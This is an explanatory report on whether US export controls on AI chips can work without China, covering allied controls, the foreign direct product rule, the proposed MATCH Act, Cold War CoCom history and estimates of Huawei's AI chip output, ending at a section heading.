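# Can US-led controls on AI computing power work without China, and what agreement would be needed?

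## What is a compute-control regime, and what would count as success?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A compute-control regime is a set of enforced rules on who may hold or use large amounts of it. The United States has been building one, aimed mainly at China, since October 2022. It consists mostly of export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain buyers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

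Whether such a regime can work without China depends on its goal, and its supporters want two different things. Some want the United States to keep a lead over China. Others want to stop every country, including the United States, from building AI systems past a certain level of danger. The same outcome can satisfy the first group and be a disaster for the second.

### Why governments reach for chips

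An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. Data and algorithms are information that can be copied across a border unseen, while chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, gives three reasons why this makes compute governable. First, training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and nobody can buy or run that many without attracting notice. Second, a government can withhold chips from one buyer and allow them to another. Third, officials can count chips and measure what each can do.

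An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend, is a data-centre processor that performs enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. The processor sits idle if it has too little HBM. A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits in layers onto discs of silicon. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the circuits' finest features, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines.

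Very few firms can do any of this. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a small number of fabs produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and that HBM and EUV machines also come from a handful of suppliers. A government that monitors those few sites can track new chips from the day they leave the factory. Finding chips that buyers already hold is much harder. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but Barnett adds that even a small untracked share could be enough for a large hidden training run.

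"Governable" also describes what could be done, and existing rules fall some way short of that. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls depend on several abilities they don't provide: checking who uses a chip after its sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping a barred customer from renting equivalent computing power online. Compute thresholds in domestic law have a similar weakness because they rely on developers' self-reported figures.

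### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, would reach that total in a little under twelve days at full rated speed. Real runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

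US export rules rate the individual chip instead, by its total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step contains two operations, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that performs 500 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 500 × 16, or 16,000. If it runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is still 16,000, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting speeds at lower precision. If the TPP differs between bit lengths, the rule uses the highest value.

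Analysts measure whole stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated processing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million. That much hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the newest US rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

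Neither unit measures memory, so two chips with the same TPP can differ a good deal in how well they run a large model. The US regime did little to account for that difference in its first two years.

### A lead or a ceiling

BIS is open about wanting a lead. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and attaches conditions meant to ensure that the buying country's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This is a relative standard, based on how far ahead one country is of another, so it can be met at any level of AI capability.

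Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt the race towards superhuman AI. He defines success as a ceiling on AI development, under which nobody trains a catastrophically dangerous system. He counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help someone build a system that would, or be modified to do either. The emphasis is on training because a model is harder to control once it exists. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a copy runs on a few. The weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, take up about one terabyte for the top open models, and a state could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

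These two aims share an origin, which is partly why people confuse them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of restricting compute to researchers who worried, around 2021 and 2022, about anyone misusing advanced AI. In Washington, the concern then narrowed to China. The essay argues against the controls, so its account of motives deserves some caution, but BIS's own wording supports its claim that the focus narrowed.

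Suppose American companies reach Barnett's danger level in 2028 and export controls hold Chinese companies back until 2030. The controls would have given the United States a two-year lead in a technology that both governments consider strategic, but they would have failed as a ceiling, because they didn't apply to the American companies that reached the danger level first. The two extra years help maintain a ceiling only if American companies also stop short of that level and use the time for something such as safety research or negotiations with Beijing, and stopping uses up the lead. Barnett acknowledges this difficulty, noting that a state that slows its own development unilaterally risks falling behind its rivals.

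Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, creates a further asymmetry between keeping a lead and enforcing a ceiling. The estimates that Barnett cites run from a threefold to a sixtyfold saving in compute each year. A developer with a tenth of the compute it needs to reach some level today would close that gap in about two years at the threefold rate and in under seven months at the sixtyfold rate, assuming it gets new methods as they appear and its stock of chips doesn't grow. A lead can survive such progress because the leading country uses the same methods and keeps advancing, but a developer that is behind will still reach a fixed ceiling. Regulators could lower the permitted amount of compute each year, but Barnett expects that approach to fail eventually if progress continues unabated, for instance if a single consumer graphics card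 became enough to train a dangerous model.

History gives some reason to expect that export controls will do little more than delay the spread of a technology. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite Britain's restrictions on textile machinery during the first industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. But one case is weak evidence about EUV lithography, which is far harder to copy than textile machinery. A delay is enough for someone who wants a lead for the next few years, but not for someone who wants the ceiling to hold.

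The conflict also runs in the other direction. A cap on training that bound both countries equally could achieve the ceiling but remove much of the value of an American lead. The lead would keep some value because the side with more chips could still run more copies of the permitted models.

### Who belongs to the regime

A compute-control regime can have three kinds of membership. The United States can act alone, relying on its own companies and on the foreign direct product rule, which extends BIS's reach to goods made entirely abroad with American technology. It can also form an allied regime with partners but without China, or a joint regime whose rules bind both the United States and China.

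The present arrangement falls between the first two. Washington imposed the October 2022 controls unilaterally, and The Cairo Review says Japan and the Netherlands were drawn in against their will. Yet Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) calls both countries critical partners in the controls on China, and warns that in the worst case they could roll back their restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

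No joint regime exists, but there are proposals for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a regime under a US–China executive council. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold for the EU's extra duties.

China's role depends on the regime's purpose. If the purpose is to preserve an American lead, China is the target, and a joint regime makes no sense because no government would agree to stay behind. If the purpose is a ceiling, China is a potential holdout, meaning a state that could defeat the regime's purpose and refuses to join. An allied regime could in principle maintain a ceiling without China's consent, but it would have to stop its own members from exceeding the ceiling and also keep China too short of compute to exceed it alone. So far the United States has attempted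 only the second.

### The controls to date

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip criteria to catch models designed to slip under them |
| December 2024 | BIS adds HBM, more chipmaking equipment and 140 listed entities |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
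| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS moves chips of the Nvidia H200's class from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China |
| November 2026 | BIS extends the controls to remote access by Chinese-headquartered companies and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

The early entries show the regulator closing gaps in what it measured. In 2022 the rule covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800, close copies of its restricted A100 and H100 with slower links, and sold them in China until the 2023 revision covered those too. Controls on HBM followed a year later. Until then, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains, the hardware controls had concentrated on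 processors and left out memory.

The AI Diffusion Rule was the closest the United States has come to a global compute-control regime. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it divided countries into three groups. A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions. Arms-embargoed states, including China and Russia, remained cut off. Everyone else fell into a middle group, where each country was capped at 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington. A company in this group could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Major cloud companies could exceed the caps by earning trusted status, but they could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and no more than 25 percent in the group as a whole. Trusted American companies also had to keep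 most of their advanced chips in the United States. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models.

Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and partner governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS promised a replacement, and the rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for eighteen months. Its rescission in November 2026 also removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

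The controls tightened and then loosened. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the TPP of the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States with that of the best chip Nvidia could legally export to restricted countries. The domestic chip's TPP was 3.54 times as high under the 2022 criteria and 23.6 times as high under the criteria in force during 2025. The ratio fell back to 3.54 when Washington approved exports of the H200 in December 2025. The calculation assumes that the controls work as written and that no firm outside their reach sells anything comparable.

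Every rule in the table binds foreigners, or Americans in their dealings with foreigners. The AI Diffusion Rule, despite its caps, was designed to keep the largest clusters in the United States and a few allied countries, and it put no limit on what a company could train there. In 2026 the government also restricted foreign access to one US developer's Mythos and Fable models, requiring a licence before they could go to any foreign person anywhere. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) covers that episode. The only federal measure aimed at large training runs at home was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Ansari notes that it only required developers above a compute threshold to report to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

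## What can the United States control alone, and where does it need allies?

Companies in at least five countries, including the United States, help make a leading AI chip. The US government can order American companies to stop selling to China. To restrict sales by the others, it relies on its claim of legal authority over goods made with American technology, and on cooperation from foreign governments that have their own reasons to keep trading with China.

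### Who makes what

American companies dominate AI chip design. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025 to Nvidia's chips, 18 percent to Google's and 11 percent to Amazon's. Engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, and two of its most popular suppliers, Cadence and Synopsys, are also American.

Nvidia, Google and Amazon send their designs for these chips to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to order. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Most HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron is the American supplier. A packaging plant, often TSMC's own, then mounts the processor and the memory side by side on one base.

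Foundries and memory makers buy their machines from a small group of toolmakers. Lithography machines come mainly from ASML in the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States make machines that lay down thin films of material and etch parts of them away. KLA, also American, makes machines that inspect the result. According to American Action Forum, the United States accounted for 41 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment in 2024, and Europe and Japan for 24 percent each. A modern fab needs all these types of machine, so it nearly always needs suppliers from the United States, Europe and Japan.

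Export controls treat ASML's EUV machines differently from the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) kind. DUV light has a longer wavelength and prints coarser features, although a chipmaker can get finer ones by exposing the same layer several times. ASML has one serious rival in the best type of DUV machine, called immersion DUV, which is Nikon of Japan. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes that SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, uses both companies' machines on its 7-nanometre production lines. (The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of chip technology, and smaller means newer.)

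The United States can cut off chip designs, design software and some kinds of chipmaking tools by itself. But it has no company that could replace ASML, and it makes only a minority of the world's HBM. If a foreign firm sells something similar to a product that only the United States bans, that firm can take the sale. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security made this point soon after the October 2022 controls, in *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply*, published by War on the Rocks. She urged each ally to control whatever its own companies dominate, because identical lists in every country would miss the tools that only ASML or Tokyo Electron can supply.

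### How American law reaches a foreign factory

BIS can claim authority over a foreign-made product because of what is in it or because of how somebody made it.

Under the de minimis rule, a whole product falls under US export rules if controlled American parts and software make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent for goods going to China. During President Trump's first term, an EUV machine bound for a Chinese customer fell below the threshold, so Washington had no legal power to stop it. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by amuse on X, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, American officials shared an intelligence assessment, the Dutch export licence lapsed and ASML never shipped the machine. In October 2023 BIS cut the threshold to zero for advanced lithography equipment.

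The foreign direct product rule deals with how a product came to be made. It is really a family of rules, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) gathered into one section of the regulations. Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI processor and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. The finished chip contains no American parts, so the de minimis rule doesn't apply. BIS can still reach it in four steps:

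1. The foundry etches its wafers with a machine that Lam Research built using American technology. The machine counts as a "direct product" of that technology even if Lam assembled it abroad.
2. The machine is a "major component" of the foundry's plant, so the chips from that plant come within reach of the rule.
3. The processor's TPP puts it on BIS's list of controlled chips.
4. The processor is going to China.

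The foundry now needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), just as it would if it were shipping the chip from California, and BIS's default is generally to refuse. The test is broader for some companies on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign firms that need a licence to buy American goods. According to a BIS table, the rule can apply when the seller knows its product will go into a part or machine that such a company has ordered.

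Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, quote Kilcrease as saying that virtually no chip can be produced without some American tools or design software. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to Korean HBM, and to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains even one US-origin chip. A chip counts as US-origin if American machines helped to make it. The Washington think tank CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025) concludes that this covers effectively every chip on earth.

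### The limits of that reach

To enforce a licence requirement at a Taiwanese or Dutch factory, BIS has to rely on what the seller tells it, on intelligence and on the host government, because the requirement doesn't put American inspectors inside. In January 2025 it made companies do more of the checking by giving them new due-diligence duties for sales of advanced chips. But buyers can fool those companies by using shell companies. American officials cited by Lind and Mastanduno say that a Chinese or Russian buyer can set one up in days, while exposing it may take years. In 2022, Kilcrease proposed using allied governments' own enforcement staff. That requires steady contact between officials, but CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that BIS has sharply reduced its staff-level dealings with foreign governments and lost experts who negotiated earlier deals.

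An American licence also doesn't replace a foreign one. Washington can punish ASML for a sale that the Dutch government has approved, but it can't revoke the Dutch approval. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology as possible punishments. Each would hurt ASML, and TSMC, Samsung and every American chip designer depend on ASML for their most advanced chips, so carrying out the threat would harm the United States too.

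The rule also gives foreign firms a reason to stop using American parts in their products. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where the American share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005 after Washington imposed similar restrictions. The same shift would probably happen more slowly in chipmaking, because chip factories can't find other suppliers as easily as satellite makers could. BIS's 2024 rule makes it even harder to avoid the controls, because a toolmaker would have to remove every chip made with American equipment, but it also gives many more companies a reason to try.

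### Where allied controls match and where they don't

The Netherlands and Japan announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, five months after the United States. Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese chipmakers stocked up in the meantime. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, according to a *Financial Times* analysis cited by CSIS, and most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. The buying continued afterwards, and *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, in the Hindustan Times, gives one estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

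| Country | Its own controls | Main gaps compared with US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No EUV sales to China since 2019; licences for top-end DUV machines since September 2023 and for two more DUV models since September 2024 | ASML could still service machines in advanced Chinese fabs as of June 2026 |
| Japan | Licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023 | No presumption of refusal; Tokyo Electron could still service its machines as of June 2026 |
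| South Korea | No matching export controls on chips, HBM or equipment for China; a separate law lets it block some transfers of industrial technology | Limits on HBM and equipment sales to China come from the US rule of December 2024 |

Servicing is the largest gap in the allies' controls. In October 2022 BIS required Americans to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if the work involved only foreign goods. KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials had to stop servicing advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch and Japanese governments did not restrict their own citizens this way. They also have no equivalent of the Entity List for Chinese chip firms, and the 2023 deal left out parts that China could use to build its own chipmaking tools.

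Weak legal authority partly explains allies' reluctance. The European Union can't impose uniform export controls, so each member state decides for itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country group that keeps a shared list of sensitive goods, adds items only by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block additions. The group's founding document also rules out controls aimed at any one country. Kilcrease expected in 2022 that allies would have to stretch their laws to impose controls. But when the Dutch and Japanese governments decided to act in 2023, existing laws gave both the powers they needed. CSIS concludes that a lack of legal authority can't fully explain allies' reluctance.

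Money is a more obvious reason. China provided 29.1 percent of ASML's net sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). China is also the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and graphite, and it has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in retaliation for American controls. South Korea is further exposed because Samsung and SK Hynix own large factories in China. The United States has granted waivers that let those factories keep receiving restricted equipment, which keeps South Korea cooperative but loosens the embargo.

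Dutch and Japanese officials can resist US controls even if they think the American concern has some basis. Park (2026) points out in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the costs fall unevenly, and argues that Washington should acknowledge and offset them. It is also hard for Washington to ask ASML to give up revenue while letting Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy inconsistent and says it has made planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

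### The MATCH Act

Many members of Congress think the allies have had enough time to match American controls. In April 2026 a bipartisan group introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and put tight controls on five Chinese chip companies, including SMIC and Huawei. American officials would first try to persuade allies to adopt equivalent rules. They would have 150 days under the Senate version, with a possible extension of 90, and 240 days under the House version. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule.

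Dutch ministers have publicly opposed the bill. In November 2026 the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that the Netherlands was working to stop it from passing. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the country "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in playing up disputes between Western countries, but the quotation is consistent with the Dutch government's actions. The European Union has since objected too, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

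The lobbying has had limited success so far. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, though it had not yet voted on this one. Toolmakers won one concession. Earlier drafts would in effect have stopped them from servicing restricted machines in China, but the latest text allows this with American permission.

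Analysts disagree about how much the servicing rule would matter. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts, and some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop working within a year without them. ChinaTalk itself doubts this. Most of those engineers are Chinese and live in China, so local firms could hire them. The fabs would have more trouble replacing spare parts. A DUV machine needs replacement lasers, which usually come from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. It isn't clear whether the bill would stop either company from delivering them, and a Beijing firm, RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute.

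*Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* objects that a fixed deadline takes away the president's freedom to bargain. It cites two DUV models that ASML needed American licences to export until September 2024, when the Dutch government updated its own controls and took over the licensing. But the example helps the bill's supporters at least as much, since the Dutch acted only after Washington had asserted control over Dutch machines. Kilcrease's 2022 proposal would add a reward to the threat. When the United States restricted exports to Russia that year, it exempted 37 countries from its extraterritorial rules once they had committed to similar controls of their own. BIS has left room for a similar exemption for South Korea.

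### The CoCom precedent

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Members met regularly in Paris to agree on which technologies to withhold from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty behind it, and members could ask for exceptions, which numbered in the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s.

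The embargo probably slowed the Soviet Union down. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own programme, but the economist Philip Hanson also concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. But the controls leaked badly. Using documents from a Soviet defector, the Pentagon calculated that theft and illicit purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

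The best-known breach came to light in 1987, when American analysts found that the Soviet Union had fitted its submarines with much quieter propellers. Investigators traced the improvement to advanced milling machines sold by Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state firm. Toshiba had at first turned the Soviet buyers away, but it agreed to sell after learning that French firms were already selling them similar equipment.

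American attempts to force allies to comply could backfire. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the order and honour their contracts. This is the closest precedent for the MATCH Act's fallback, although defiance would be much more damaging today because ASML depends on American technology.

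Lind and Mastanduno think the present controls will do worse than CoCom, mainly because China is better at using foreign technology than the Soviet Union was. The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology but struggled to copy it or spread it through its economy, partly because factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to try anything new. Chinese firms learned from foreign technology and came to dominate whole industries, including solar cells and lithium-ion batteries. US allies also have far more to lose than they did during the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most a tenth of CoCom members' total trade, and most of those members had joined a military alliance against Moscow. Lind and Mastanduno therefore oppose proposals for a new CoCom, which they fear would push countries such as South Korea to refuse to choose a side.

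Chipmaking depends on far fewer suppliers than most of what CoCom tried to control. Lind and Mastanduno accept that friendly countries held the key technologies during the Cold War and hold them today, but they give little weight to how few companies now supply them. Toshiba could point to a French competitor, but ASML has none in EUV lithography, so the Dutch government's decision in 2019 was enough on its own to close off the legal supply to China. China's success with solar cells is also weak evidence about lithography, because its solar companies could draw on foreign expertise and investment, while its chipmakers have never been able to buy an EUV machine.

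The reply is much weaker for other equipment. Chinese fabs already own hundreds of DUV machines, and ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require. With so few suppliers, each supplier's government is also harder to replace. CoCom's other members could have kept most of their embargo in place if Norway had left, but an embargo on EUV machines can't survive without the Netherlands. The Dutch government hasn't threatened to lift the EUV embargo, and its quarrel with Washington is over older machines and servicing.

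## How much computing power can China produce for itself?

Chinese chipmakers make AI chips in large numbers even without EUV machines. Huawei's Ascend chips provide about 80 percent of the computing power of Chinese-made AI chips, so an estimate of Huawei's output covers most of China's. The most detailed public estimate is in Epoch AI's 2026 study *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

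### Where "less than 4 percent" comes from

Memory is the hardest component for Huawei to get. Epoch therefore estimates how much of each type of memory Huawei could obtain in 2026, matches each type to the Ascend model it fits, and calculates how many chips that memory would supply.

| Ascend model | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
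| 910C | Korean HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch gives the numbers of chips and the overall total. The other figures in the last column follow from the chips' rated speeds. An Ascend 950 of either type performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so each 950 counts as roughly half an H100. Subtracting the 950s from Epoch's total leaves 340,000 H100-equivalents for the 910C, or about 0.8 per chip.

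The older 910C has more silicon than the 950. Its two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, measure about 665 square millimetres each, compared with about 400 for the 950's. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC. Epoch thinks Huawei made the dies smaller for the 950 because it now depends on SMIC, and a large die is more likely to contain a defect, especially on a less mature production line.

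Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be 3.8 percent of that. Nvidia's total is about 26 times Huawei's because Nvidia would make 3.9 times as many chips and its average chip is rated 6.6 times as fast. Even at the ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, Huawei's total would be only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

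Some of the inputs are uncertain. The 750,000 figure is a reported shipment plan, not a count of deliveries, and Epoch infers the amount of smuggled memory from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, a method it calls highly speculative. But the total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. Rated speed probably overstates Huawei's position, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and leaves more of the hardware idle.

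*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's late-2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar result by multiplying assumed chip numbers by the speeds on each company's published roadmap. In his middle case, Huawei made under 3 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, falling to 1 percent by 2027. His high case doubled the number of Huawei chips and gave 5 percent for 2025, 4 percent for 2026 and 2 percent for 2027. McGuire called the high case very aggressive, but it assumed 800,000 Ascends in 2025, which is what Epoch now thinks Huawei made. The US Commerce Department had said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Analysts who favour the controls, as McGuire does, have therefore tended to underestimate chip numbers. Their conclusion that Huawei makes far less computing power than Nvidia has held up better, because even doubling the number of Huawei chips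 leaves it far behind.

### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

Much of this output relies on foreign-made components. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. According to Epoch, Huawei got around the export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) puts the number of dies obtained this way at more than 2.9 million.

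Huawei got much of its Korean memory because of the timing of the HBM controls. BIS announced them on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM in those few weeks. Chinese buyers obtained 13 million stacks from all suppliers, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

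Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. Without it, and without smuggled HBM, Huawei would have only the 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese memory. Those 990,000 chips have the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei couldn't make 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They thought Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch's estimate of 240,000 is close, but it isn't independent confirmation because Epoch takes its figures for Chinese HBM production from SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues did not anticipate the 950PR. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei then designed half of its 2026 chips around it.

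Huawei could do this because running a model has two stages that place different demands on a chip. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. Huawei sells the 950PR for this stage. In the second, the model generates the answer, which requires reading its weights from memory again and again. Huawei therefore saves its HBM for the 950DT, which moves data two and a half times as fast as the 950PR.

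### Memory now, processor speed later

HBM is made of DRAM, ordinary computer memory, stacked in layers with vertical electrical connections through them. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could make about 250,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2025 but was using only 5,000 of them for HBM at the end of that year. Switching a production line to HBM takes extra tools, and CXMT's yields are still poor. SMIC, by contrast, has spare processor capacity. Patel and colleagues calculate that it could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity.

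SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch feeds these figures into a version of its model in which Huawei gets only Chinese HBM and makes no chips with slower memory. It then splits Nvidia's advantage into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power each gets from a gigabyte of it:

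2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The total gap halves because China makes far more HBM. But Nvidia also gets much more computing power from each gigabyte by 2028, so extra memory does less to help Huawei catch up. The figure of 9 is uncertain because it depends on how much memory Nvidia puts on its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch assumes 256 gigabytes, while reports have ranged from 192 to about 1,000.

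Huawei's processors lag behind Nvidia's because of the embargo on EUV machines. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to fits 224 million. Huawei still plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation, mostly by putting more or larger dies in each package. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. In 2027, the rated speed of Nvidia's Rubin will be 17.5 times that of the Ascend 950. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei has since moved the next Ascend, the 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. If the 960DT is twice as fast as the 950, as planned, Rubin would be about nine times as fast as the 960DT.

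Epoch expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. This probably understates Huawei's total output from Chinese parts, since it leaves out chips with slower memory, like the 950PR. Huawei has announced a 960PR for late 2027. If that chip also used slower memory and Huawei made 750,000 of them in 2028, Huawei's output would rise to nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's.

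Heavy smuggling would make more difference. In one case Epoch examines, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers. Its output would then reach 11 million H100-equivalents, about 11 percent of Nvidia's, but the memory would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch considers implausible.

Epoch offers only a rough calculation for 2030. It assumes that China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia makes in 2028, and a smaller share of what it makes in 2030.

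Huawei compares somewhat better on the total memory bandwidth of the chips it produces, meaning how fast they can move data to and from memory. This matters more for generating answers than for training. On that measure, Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

### The other chipmakers and China's share of the world

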